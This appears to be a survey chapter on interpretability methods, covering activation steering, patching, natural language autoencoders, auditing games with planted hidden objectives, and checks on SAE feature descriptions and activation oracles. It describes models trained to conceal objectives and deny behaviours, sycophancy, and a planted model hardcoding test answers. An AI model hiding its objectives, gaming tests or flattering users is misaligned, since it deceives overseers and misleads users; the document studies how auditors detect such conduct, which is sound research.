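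| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Nobody had checked the judge against human labels, so small differences here mean little. Raj dropped 12 of the 288 sets of replies before judging because at least one reply in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 under steering. Unfinished replies would be better reported as a separate outcome, since they are an effect of the intervention.

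### Finding where to intervene

Testing every component this way would require judging a very large number of responses. In a model with 1,000 attention heads, 30 responses to each of 50 prompts for each head would come to 1.5 million. In *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues avoid this by scoring each head on responses the model has already written.

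In one of their tasks, the model first answers "What is truth?" under an instruction to respond in prose and under an instruction to respond in verse. The researchers then rerun the prose prompt with one head's activation $z$ copied from the verse run, and calculate

$$\log p(r_{\text{verse}} \mid \text{prose prompt},\, z) - \log p(r_{\text{prose}} \mid \text{prose prompt},\, z)$$

where each $r$ is a complete stored response. A high score means that the copied activation makes the verse response more probable relative to the prose one. The researchers rank all the heads by this score, steer the top few percent during free generation, and have a judge assess the new text. This is a sensible use of log-probability, because the final verdict doesn't depend on the wording of the stored responses.

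The workshop paper reports that all its variants consistently chose better heads than probes or random selection. A later version, *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026), reports more mixed results, averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. One steering method made Qwen-14B refuse harmless requests 46% of the time with heads chosen by patching, 20% with heads chosen by probes and 25% with random heads. But another steering method produced verse 45% of the time with heads chosen by probes and only 20% with heads chosen by patching.

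The sycophancy task shows why the contrast matters. One prompt says the user loves a haiku, the other says the user hates it, and both ask for a critique. Steering succeeds if the new reply points out more flaws. With one steering method, Qwen-14B pointed out more flaws 78% of the time with the patched heads and 64% with random heads. However, the model may be agreeing with a user who now seems to hate the haiku. The result supports the claim that these heads carry the user's opinion, which is different from claiming that they make the model agree with it.

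### Editing an explanation and steering with the difference

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can also produce a steering direction, because one of its two models turns text back into an activation. A researcher can edit the NLA's explanation of an activation, convert the original and edited versions into activations, and steer with the difference between them. If the explanation describes something the model being studied uses, steering should have a predictable effect on its output.

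Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the line break after "grab it" already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and added the resulting direction only at the line break.

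When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded roughly half the time, and some completions were odd; one added a note about humorous context. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on the older Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

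In the second experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanation at the last character of the reward tag, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model at that token only. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

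The second experiment is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using. In the first, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. In the second, the researchers changed only whether even numbers were good or bad, so the model had to use that information to arrive at an odd number. The comparison with a random vector also makes it less likely that any disturbance at that token would have had the same effect.

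The direction may instead have only weakened the influence of the system prompt, which would also produce more odd numbers because the user had asked for one. A researcher could test this by having the user ask for any number. The model should mostly choose odd numbers if it now treats even ones as penalised, but return to the mix it gives without the reward code if it is only ignoring the reward. The original behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

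### Sycophancy and refusal as fixed choices

Many studies of sycophancy avoid free text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions and told them to reply with only a letter, partly to avoid needing an LLM judge. When the prompt included a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average.

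To find the cause, the researchers swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion. Removing the opinion's activation reduced sycophancy, and inserting it into a neutral run produced sycophancy. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did this at layer 32, the model's last layer. Swapping activations there is close to swapping the answers, so it shows little about how the opinion changed the answer.

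*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this problem. Besides adding a wrong opinion to the prompt, they made a version with no opinion and two answer labels swapped. The model's letter changes in both cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both cases, so they probably just retrieve the answer. Some earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Ablating a small set of these removed most of the sycophancy and barely lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

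They also tested trivia questions that had no answer letters, and 8 of the 10 most important early heads were the same. This is good evidence that the heads don't just carry a letter. But they still measured a logit difference, this time between the first tokens of a correct and an incorrect answer.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) checked freely generated text in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. Steering Qwen2.5-7B away from refusal cut its refusal rate on 64 harmful prompts from 98% to 3%. Steering against sycophancy lowered the average sycophancy score assigned by a judge from 80.2 to 38.7. To trace how the steering worked, they compared the steered and unsteered models on the same partial responses, at positions where the models' most likely next tokens differed. Using the same partial responses keeps the runs aligned even though the models would have generated different texts.

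| Study | What the internal measurement compares | Check in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Answer letters | None |
| Chen, Ying and colleagues | Answer letters | Questions without letters, but scored on the first token |
| Raj | Two fixed answers | Judge scores for three of the seven behaviours |
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Two complete stored responses | Judge assesses newly generated responses |
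| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Refusal log-odds, preferred next tokens or stored answers | Refusal classifier and sycophancy judge |

Questions with fixed answers make it easier to find candidate components. But agreeing with a user that the answer is B is a much narrower behaviour than telling a user that their friend was wrong. An attention head found using exam questions may not affect the advice a model gives about a quarrel, so the researcher still has to ablate the head and read the advice the model then writes.

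### When steering follows the answer letter

A direction built from multiple-choice prompts may represent the answer letters more than the concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset of actions labeled taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built each direction from prompts where A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, then changed what the letters meant while keeping the direction fixed.

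Suppose a direction is meant to favour "expected", which was answer C in the original prompts, and the new prompts use A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. Steering should now favour A if the direction represents the concept, but still favour C if it represents the old answer letter.

The old letter had a larger effect than the intended concept under all five new labellings. With the original labels, steering shifted the log-probability difference between the two answers by 4.63, but there the letter and the concept pointed to the same answer. With the labels in the example, averaged over three such directions, the shift was 3.00 towards the old letter and −0.33 towards the intended concept. A weaker effect remained when the options were X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, so a direction tied to C also favoured Z and 3.

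Gao and colleagues found that a component with 15% of the direction's squared length produced 96% of this effect. The effect nearly vanished when they built the direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared.

This result varies by dataset and model, so researchers have to check each case. On Social Chemistry 101, another dataset about social norms, steering followed the concept under every labelling. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, steering followed the letter in three models and the concept in Qwen.

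They also compared the effects of published CAA directions on A/B questions and on free text, using three judges whose scores closely matched human scores. The refusal direction strongly raised the A/B score but didn't increase refusal in free text. The sycophancy direction lowered the A/B score but made free text more sycophantic. Relabelling the answers can reveal whether a direction tracks the answer letters, but it can't replace the free-text test.

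### What a successful intervention leaves open

Steering can push activations to values that the model never produces by itself. In the rhyme experiment, "rabbit" disappeared only when the added vector was at least half as long as the original activation. A change that large may activate pathways that are normally dormant, or damage the computation. In Raj's experiments, stronger steering correlated with worse predictions of ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82). Patching uses values from a real run but combines them with activations from another run, and this mixture may never occur naturally. It helps to compare the size of the change with the natural difference between prompts that do and don't produce the behaviour, and to check whether smaller changes have smaller effects.

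Backup components can create the opposite problem by hiding a real cause when a researcher ablates one component at a time. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), Yan, Wei and colleagues show that changing two heads together in GPT-2 small can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Testing every pair of its 144 heads would take 10,296 experiments, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test exhaustively.

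One method gives each component a setting from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully replaced), adjusts all the settings together, and penalises intermediate values until only a few components remain selected. On GPT-2 medium, this was 229 times as fast as adding components one by one and worked nearly as well. The method still scores the probabilities of fixed continuations, so a researcher would have to test the selected group by generating text.

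Finally, a direction can cause a behaviour without being its usual cause. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested this by giving Qwen2.5-7B the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic or not, then putting activation values from the non-sycophantic run into the sycophantic one. Replacing only the value along the sycophancy direction, which had worked well for steering, removed 30% of the difference the instructions made to the model's preference between two stored answers. Replacing everything except that value removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%.

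Refusal looked simpler. The researchers ablated the connections that contribute most to the refusal direction, which made the model strongly favour compliance. Restoring only the value along that direction recovered 94% of the lost refusal signal. This result is less surprising than it sounds, because they had chosen the connections for their effect on that value. They also measured the recovery at the end of the prompt rather than in generated text, and don't claim that all natural refusal depends on one direction.

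A researcher who has only steered a model can claim that adding a direction makes the model's replies more sycophantic. To claim that the model sides with users because of that direction, the researcher also needs to swap the direction's natural values between ordinary runs and show that the model's advice changes.

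## Testing tools on models with a planted cause

Researchers rarely know the true cause of an ordinary model's behaviour, so they sometimes plant one to check explanations against. They train a hidden behaviour, objective or secret into a model and ask an investigator (a person or another language model) to find it. Since they know what they planted, they can mark the investigator's answer right or wrong, however open-ended the model's outputs are. Researchers call the trained model a *model organism* and the search an *auditing game*.

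### How to design the test

1. *Plant the cause.* Fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new examples. In *transcript distillation*, the examples are conversations that show the behaviour. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they are invented articles and reports that describe it. Further training often teaches the model to deny the behaviour.
2. *Verify that the behaviour exists.* Compare the behaviour rate with that of the original model. If the behaviour should occur only in some situations, check that it is rare in others.
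3. *Blind the investigator.* The investigator may know what kind of thing to look for, but not the answer. An AI investigator also shouldn't have learned about the planted model from its own training data.
4. *Compare with and without the tool.* Give both investigators the same chat access and the same budget, so that the only difference is the tool.
5. *Grade against a fixed rubric.* Decide what counts as finding the cause before grading the reports.

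In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used this design with three kinds of secretive model. Like the models in the earlier activation oracle tests, the first hints at a secret word, such as "gold". The second follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, but won't reveal the instruction. The third gives advice that fits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

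To verify that the first model had learned its word, they asked it for hints about any word of its choice and measured how often it picked the secret one. On checks like this, all three kinds of model did much better than the original models, and about as well as the original models did when given the secret in their prompt.

The investigator was a small language model that guessed the secret from one exchange. When the exchange was a direct question about the secret, the best techniques needed no access to activations. One of them, *prefilling*, starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Such techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. SAEs and the *logit lens* also helped on these two secrets, but less. The logit lens lists the tokens that an intermediate activation would favour if it were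 the model's final activation.

Almost no method revealed the secret word when the model was asked about it directly. A model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so the secret may not be present in its activations. On ordinary prompts, where the model was using its secret, the logit lens and SAEs helped in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original models. These readings didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, where the original model could already decode some Base64.

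### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective, which is broader than a single fact. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which scores responses so that the chatbot can learn to write ones that score well. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

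That result is limited evidence about interpretability, because success in earlier work on this task depended on access to the model's training data. Someone who can search the data may just find a document about the objective. Even an SAE can work as a kind of search engine. Earlier auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents about the objective and failed with one trained without them.

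Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore audited a similar model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA and an SAE that they trained only on generic text. The model had first been trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These include favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

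The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game. To succeed, it had to establish that the model under investigation knew its odd habits matched documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader's results matched theirs, and then froze the rubric.

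Agents with the NLA found the root cause without access to any training data. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. SAEs gave no reliable gain in either setting. They revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA didn't significantly raise the number of habits found, so its main use was to explain odd behaviour that the agent had already noticed.

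The NLA did not help agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents. These agents found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". They did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those agents mostly searched data from the later stages of training.

This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal a planted objective, but the comparison with SAEs favoured the NLA in some ways. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so it inherited what that model had learned about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained both tools at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team had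 also added a rubric clause that credits evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but helps a tool that can name the cause in a sentence.

### AuditBench

A single planted model can't show how well a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting 14 behaviours in four ways each. The behaviours include flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either transcripts or synthetic documents, then trained the model not to confess using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO. Supervised fine-tuning uses only examples of not confessing, while KTO also penalises confessions and produces models that confess less.

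The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts at each model with each tool. In each attempt, it wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. This rule is lenient, but it was the same for every tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's side of the conversation, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
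| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to generate many varied prompts, and none of them reads activations. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat (34.5–35.0%).

Whether tools that read or change activations helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. On models trained with synthetic documents and the weaker method of preventing confessions, the five tools of this kind raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the corresponding models trained with transcripts, they changed success by less than a percentage point. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

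A tool can also produce a useful clue that doesn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents used their budget investigating these.

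Sometimes the clue did help. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. However, this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop the tools. Prefilling with generated prompts also succeeded in 15 attempts.

### Separating the tool from good questions

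A tool's success is weak evidence for the value of looking inside a model if an investigator could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this by varying how the models are trained to explain their decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields such as colour and horsepower. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third were not trained to give explanations.

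The investigator saw ten decisions and, in some runs, a tool's output on the same ten cases. It then had to predict further decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best possible accuracy, $D$ is the ten decisions, $V$ is the model's explanation and $W$ is the tool's output. The term $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about the decision $Y$ on a new case $X$. If the tool only repeats what the explanation contains, $I$ is zero and the tool can't raise the best possible accuracy. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, the best possible accuracy rises by at most 10 percentage points. A real investigator may gain less than that, or may be misled by the tool's output.

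When models explained their rules correctly, asking for the explanation gave 81.8% accuracy, higher than any interpretability tool. When models had not been trained to explain their rules, accuracy was 75.0% without a tool and 79.7% with relevance patching, the best tool. This gradient method estimates how much each field affects the decision. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

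Whether a field was in the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. This suggests that the logit lens mainly detected that the prompt mentioned a colour, for example, rather than that the colour was part of the rule.

### Traces of narrow training

Planted tests can also be too easy. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 planted models with the models they were finetuned from. They ran each pair on 10,000 random web passages and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, but the difference still revealed it. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about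 cake when they added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI investigator with this information identified at least the general topic of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator that lacked this information but could send 50 prompts to both models identified at least the topic for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced the activations along the trace with those of the original model. This made the planted models worse at predicting their own training documents. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the traces are overfitting. Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces, so a tool that works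 on narrowly trained models may find little in an ordinary chatbot.

Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft. They trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations, which made the interpretability tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated data.

### One behaviour, many training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ask how much a test result depends on how researchers planted the behaviour. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, giving each model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, nearly always within 6 points of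 a reference model. This makes it hard to attribute a difference in detection to a stronger quirk.

Detection still varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. The most consistent result was that quirks were harder to detect with the most realistic method, which added the quirk to the data for a late stage of the model's original training. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

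They also trained 96 further models on responses generated with models or prompts that already produced the quirk. When the responses came from one of the trained models, oracle accuracy averaged 16.3%, possibly because these responses look more natural than the original training data, so the new model learns the quirk without the unusual style. All the models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones. But the rates vary enough that a tool's score on models trained in one way can't be taken as its general success rate.

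Adding unrelated data doesn't reliably fix the problem. Minder and colleagues found that even one part unrelated data to ten parts quirk data greatly weakened the traces, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, detection fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

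Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so. Their models had almost no readable traces to begin with, and the chat data gave the models' written reasoning a recognisable style. They recommend checking a planted model's general knowledge, conversation and reasoning as well as its behaviour rate. They also recommend blending the planted model's weights with the original's:

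$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

With $q = 0.8$, a model that the researchers had trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients did so about as often as before. At $q = 0.6$, the rate fell below their threshold. The model's medical accuracy recovered as $q$ decreased, so a researcher can look for a value that keeps the behaviour and restores most of the lost accuracy.

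Such damage can also make a test unfairly hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that the *Pando* models without explanations had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. When they retrained 80 of these models with a different method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens failed on *Pando* partly because the models were damaged.

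### Content missing from the prompt

In many of these games, the investigator looks for something the prompt doesn't mention. A model with the secret word "gold" may represent gold while answering a question that has nothing to do with metals. Karvonen and colleagues describe a simple strategy based on this, in which the investigator lists the concepts active in the activation where the model's reply begins and flags any that don't appear in the conversation. Similar strategies work on the model that tries to get high scores from its reward model.

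A natural cause is usually a feature of the prompt. In the earlier `randomNum(max, min)` example, anyone can see the misleading parameter names in the code. A tool that reports "maximum", "minimum" and "random number" may describe the activation correctly without showing that those names caused the error.

This could explain why tools that did well in auditing games gave no uplift on CHIVE's natural behaviours. But the tasks also differ in other ways. In an auditing game, the task is usually to identify the hidden behaviour, while in CHIVE it is to predict whether a particular edit would change a known one. A fairer comparison would use a planted behaviour whose cause is in the prompt. *Pando* does this, and SAEs and the logit lens gave no reliable gain there either, which supports Karvonen and colleagues' account. The gradient methods that did help on *Pando* weren't tested on CHIVE, so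 it would be sensible to try them there next.

Interpretability tools can still help when the prompt mentions the planted cause, though the results are mixed. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases in medical models that depend on the patient's age, gender or race, which the prompt mentions. All three interpretability tools they tested helped investigators find the racial bias, a tendency to give Asian patients low doses. But honesty steering made the investigators' reports on the age bias worse.

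Some natural causes also resemble planted ones. In the earlier case of an English prompt answered in Russian, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible cue. Planted tests are probably most informative about problems like this, where unusual training has left the model with an association that the prompt doesn't explain.

### What planted tests can still support

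Zhong and colleagues defend planted tests as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. If a tool can't find a simple rule in a small model, it is unlikely to find a subtle objective in a large one. On this argument, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. The argument holds only if the planted model is easier to interpret than a real one, and the damaged *Pando* models show that this isn't guaranteed. A failure is more convincing when the tool fails on several models that were trained in different ways and still work normally.

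Because the cause is known, planted tests also reveal problems that tests on natural behaviours can't, such as an agent that had the right clue and ignored it, or steering that produced a false confession. Researchers can also train a model to conceal its objective, which matters if they worry that a future model might do the same. If the concern is that someone has secretly fine-tuned a model on a narrow set of examples, the traces of that training are what an auditor should look for.

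A more realistic test could start from the quarrels, with researchers training a model to take the user's side whenever the user mentions having already apologised. The apology would be one ordinary detail among many, so an investigator couldn't find the cause by looking for a concept missing from the prompt. The researchers would plant the behaviour in several ways, make sure the resulting models show it equally often, and check that they still give sensible advice on other subjects. They would also include models with nothing planted, to see how often investigators report a hidden cause anyway. Investigators shouldn't get the original model for comparison, because Szablewski and colleagues' best results generally depended on having one, and many real models have no natural equivalent.

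The investigator without the tool should be able to edit prompts, since a real auditor could. Anyone who thought to delete the apology and sample 30 new replies would quickly find this cause. The test should therefore also record how many edits each investigator needed, because a tool that highlighted the apology early would save time even if both investigators eventually found the cause.

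## Checking descriptions of internals written in plain language

Testing a tool on a planted cause shows whether it helps an investigator, but not whether each sentence it produces is true. SAE feature descriptions, activation oracles and NLAs all describe activations in open-ended text, which has no reference answer either. Suppose a model is writing advice about a quarrel between friends and one of these tools returns "the user wants reassurance". The activation may contain this information, but the tool may also have inferred it from the surrounding words, or it may produce the same sentence for any conversation about friends.

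### Scoring the description of a feature

To describe an SAE feature, software collects the texts on which the feature is most active, and a language model summarises what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. In *detection*, the scorer predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, it classifies marked tokens in a passage as fitting the description or not. In *simulation*, it predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

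A high score doesn't show what the feature does to the model's output, and it may not depend on the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Passages on which the feature was active had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the other passages had 3.6. The counts differ because the software marks only strongly active tokens in the first group, but also counts weakly active ones when deciding how many tokens to mark in the second.

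A rule that only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. Chen had built the number of marks in the inactive passages into the rule, but a version without this information still scored 90.2% on new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

A token's position can also reveal the answer. Neuronpedia cuts most passages so that the feature's strongest token is exactly in the middle, and a rule that predicts activity only there reaches a correlation of 0.73 with the real values. When Chen cut passages at random places, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real values if it read the right description, and 0.01 if it read another feature's. Descriptions therefore carry information, but a published score is a poor measure of how much. Chen didn't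 find that the language models exploited the number of marks, or that the flaws changed which features ranked highest. An easy remedy is to report the best score that a rule can get without the description, and the score with shuffled descriptions.

A description can also fit a feature that has nothing to do with what the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs get similar scores whether they are trained on models with random weights or on trained models. One hypothesis is that text already has the kind of structure an SAE extracts, and a random network largely preserves it. Korznikov and colleagues fixed an SAE's encoder at random values, so training had no influence on when each feature was active. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7.

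### One description for many features

Even an accurate description may not distinguish one feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models. The experts had used 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers.

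Identifying one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which is 2.85 bits too few, so a reader must still choose among about $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features. Many of these labels are about singular and plural forms, so labels for a random sample of features might overlap less. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap more, but didn't test this.

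Overlap between labels matters when a researcher acts on one. If someone removes "the flattery feature" and the model still flatters users, other features with the same label may be the reason. Detection can't reveal this because it tests each feature separately. McCann proposes comparing each feature with similar ones. For each pair, the scorer reads two texts, one on which only the first feature is active and one on which only the second is, and uses the first feature's label to decide which is which. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%.

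### Scoring features without describing them

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid using descriptions. In their main test, *intruder detection*, a person or a language model sees five short passages. Four activate the feature being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Guessing would identify the intruder 20% of the time. If the evaluator can pick it out, the feature has a recognisable pattern, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

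The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 features of a small model and were right 64% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Accuracy rose to 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of a feature's activity, which is a reason to test weaker activity too. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues warn in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdworker evaluations typically use only the inputs with the highest activity, which makes the results unreliable.

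Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the intruder task had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Paulo and Belrose also compared several automatic methods with the human scores on the same features:

| Automatic score | Needs a description? | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the passages, from a small specially trained model | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
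| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Fuzzing did about as well as the new methods, so the main gain is that the result no longer depends on how well another model writes descriptions. The intruder task may also have a shortcut. The highlights mark active tokens in the four real passages but random tokens in the intruder, so an evaluator might spot the intruder because its highlights look scattered. A baseline like Chen's would be worth running here too. Intruder detection also does not test whether a particular description is right, so a researcher who wants to claim that a feature represents flattery still has to test that description.

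### What an activation oracle might be reading

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, which makes its output even more open-ended than a feature label. At each placeholder token in its prompt, the oracle has an activation $r$ of its own. Software adds the direction of the other model's activation $h$, rescaled to the length of $r$:

$$\tilde r = r + s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

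The strength $s$ is normally 1. About 60% of the training examples ask for nearby words, so the oracle becomes good at recovering them. This causes a problem called *text inversion*. If the oracle describes a model as unsure about modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic" from the previous sentence, which anyone could have read in the transcript.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested a released activation oracle on Qwen3-32B while that model reasoned through puzzles. A judge classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague. A typical vague answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits nearly any maths problem. The specific answers were often wrong. For example, during a puzzle about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was uncertain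 about the number of fish in a pond.

One experiment controlled for text inversion by giving the model either a complete problem or one with a key fact missing, and making it write the same words at the point where the oracle read its activations. If the oracle relied on more than those words, its answers should sometimes have differed between the two versions. Its answer about whether information was missing was the same in 53 of 54 cases. This result can't show whether the oracle missed the difference or the activations at those words didn't contain it.

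An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it may be able to answer correctly without any activations. Jakkli and colleagues tested this on topics that Chinese models are known to lie about. The oracle's answers were comparable or better without the activations. This control takes only one extra run, so there is little reason to skip it.

### AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark, AObench, based on these complaints. Its 11 tasks include naming a secret word, predicting a number in a hidden equation, and telling whether a model is about to backtrack. One task repeats the control above by presenting identical tokens from different contexts and checking whether the oracle's answers differ. In others, a judge rates whether an answer is specific and whether it is obviously wrong.

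To train a better oracle, they also had a language model split written reasoning into two parts and ask a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. Training on these questions instead of the old ones raised the AObench score, which is adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading several layers, training on the model's own writing, and adding the activations more strongly raised it to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The oracle initially hallucinated more as its answers became more specific, but the later changes raised its score for avoiding hallucinations from 68.8% to 84.6%.

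Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal. They also mention an early run in which a model that read the preceding text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence, but this comparison matters most to someone who already has the transcript.

How researchers score an oracle can greatly change the result. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. When Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the written answers, the AUROC was 0.83. They think this largely explains the poor results in earlier work. However, Jakkli and colleagues had reported AUROCs of only about 0.55 to 0.60 for sycophancy, so their models or prompts probably differed too.

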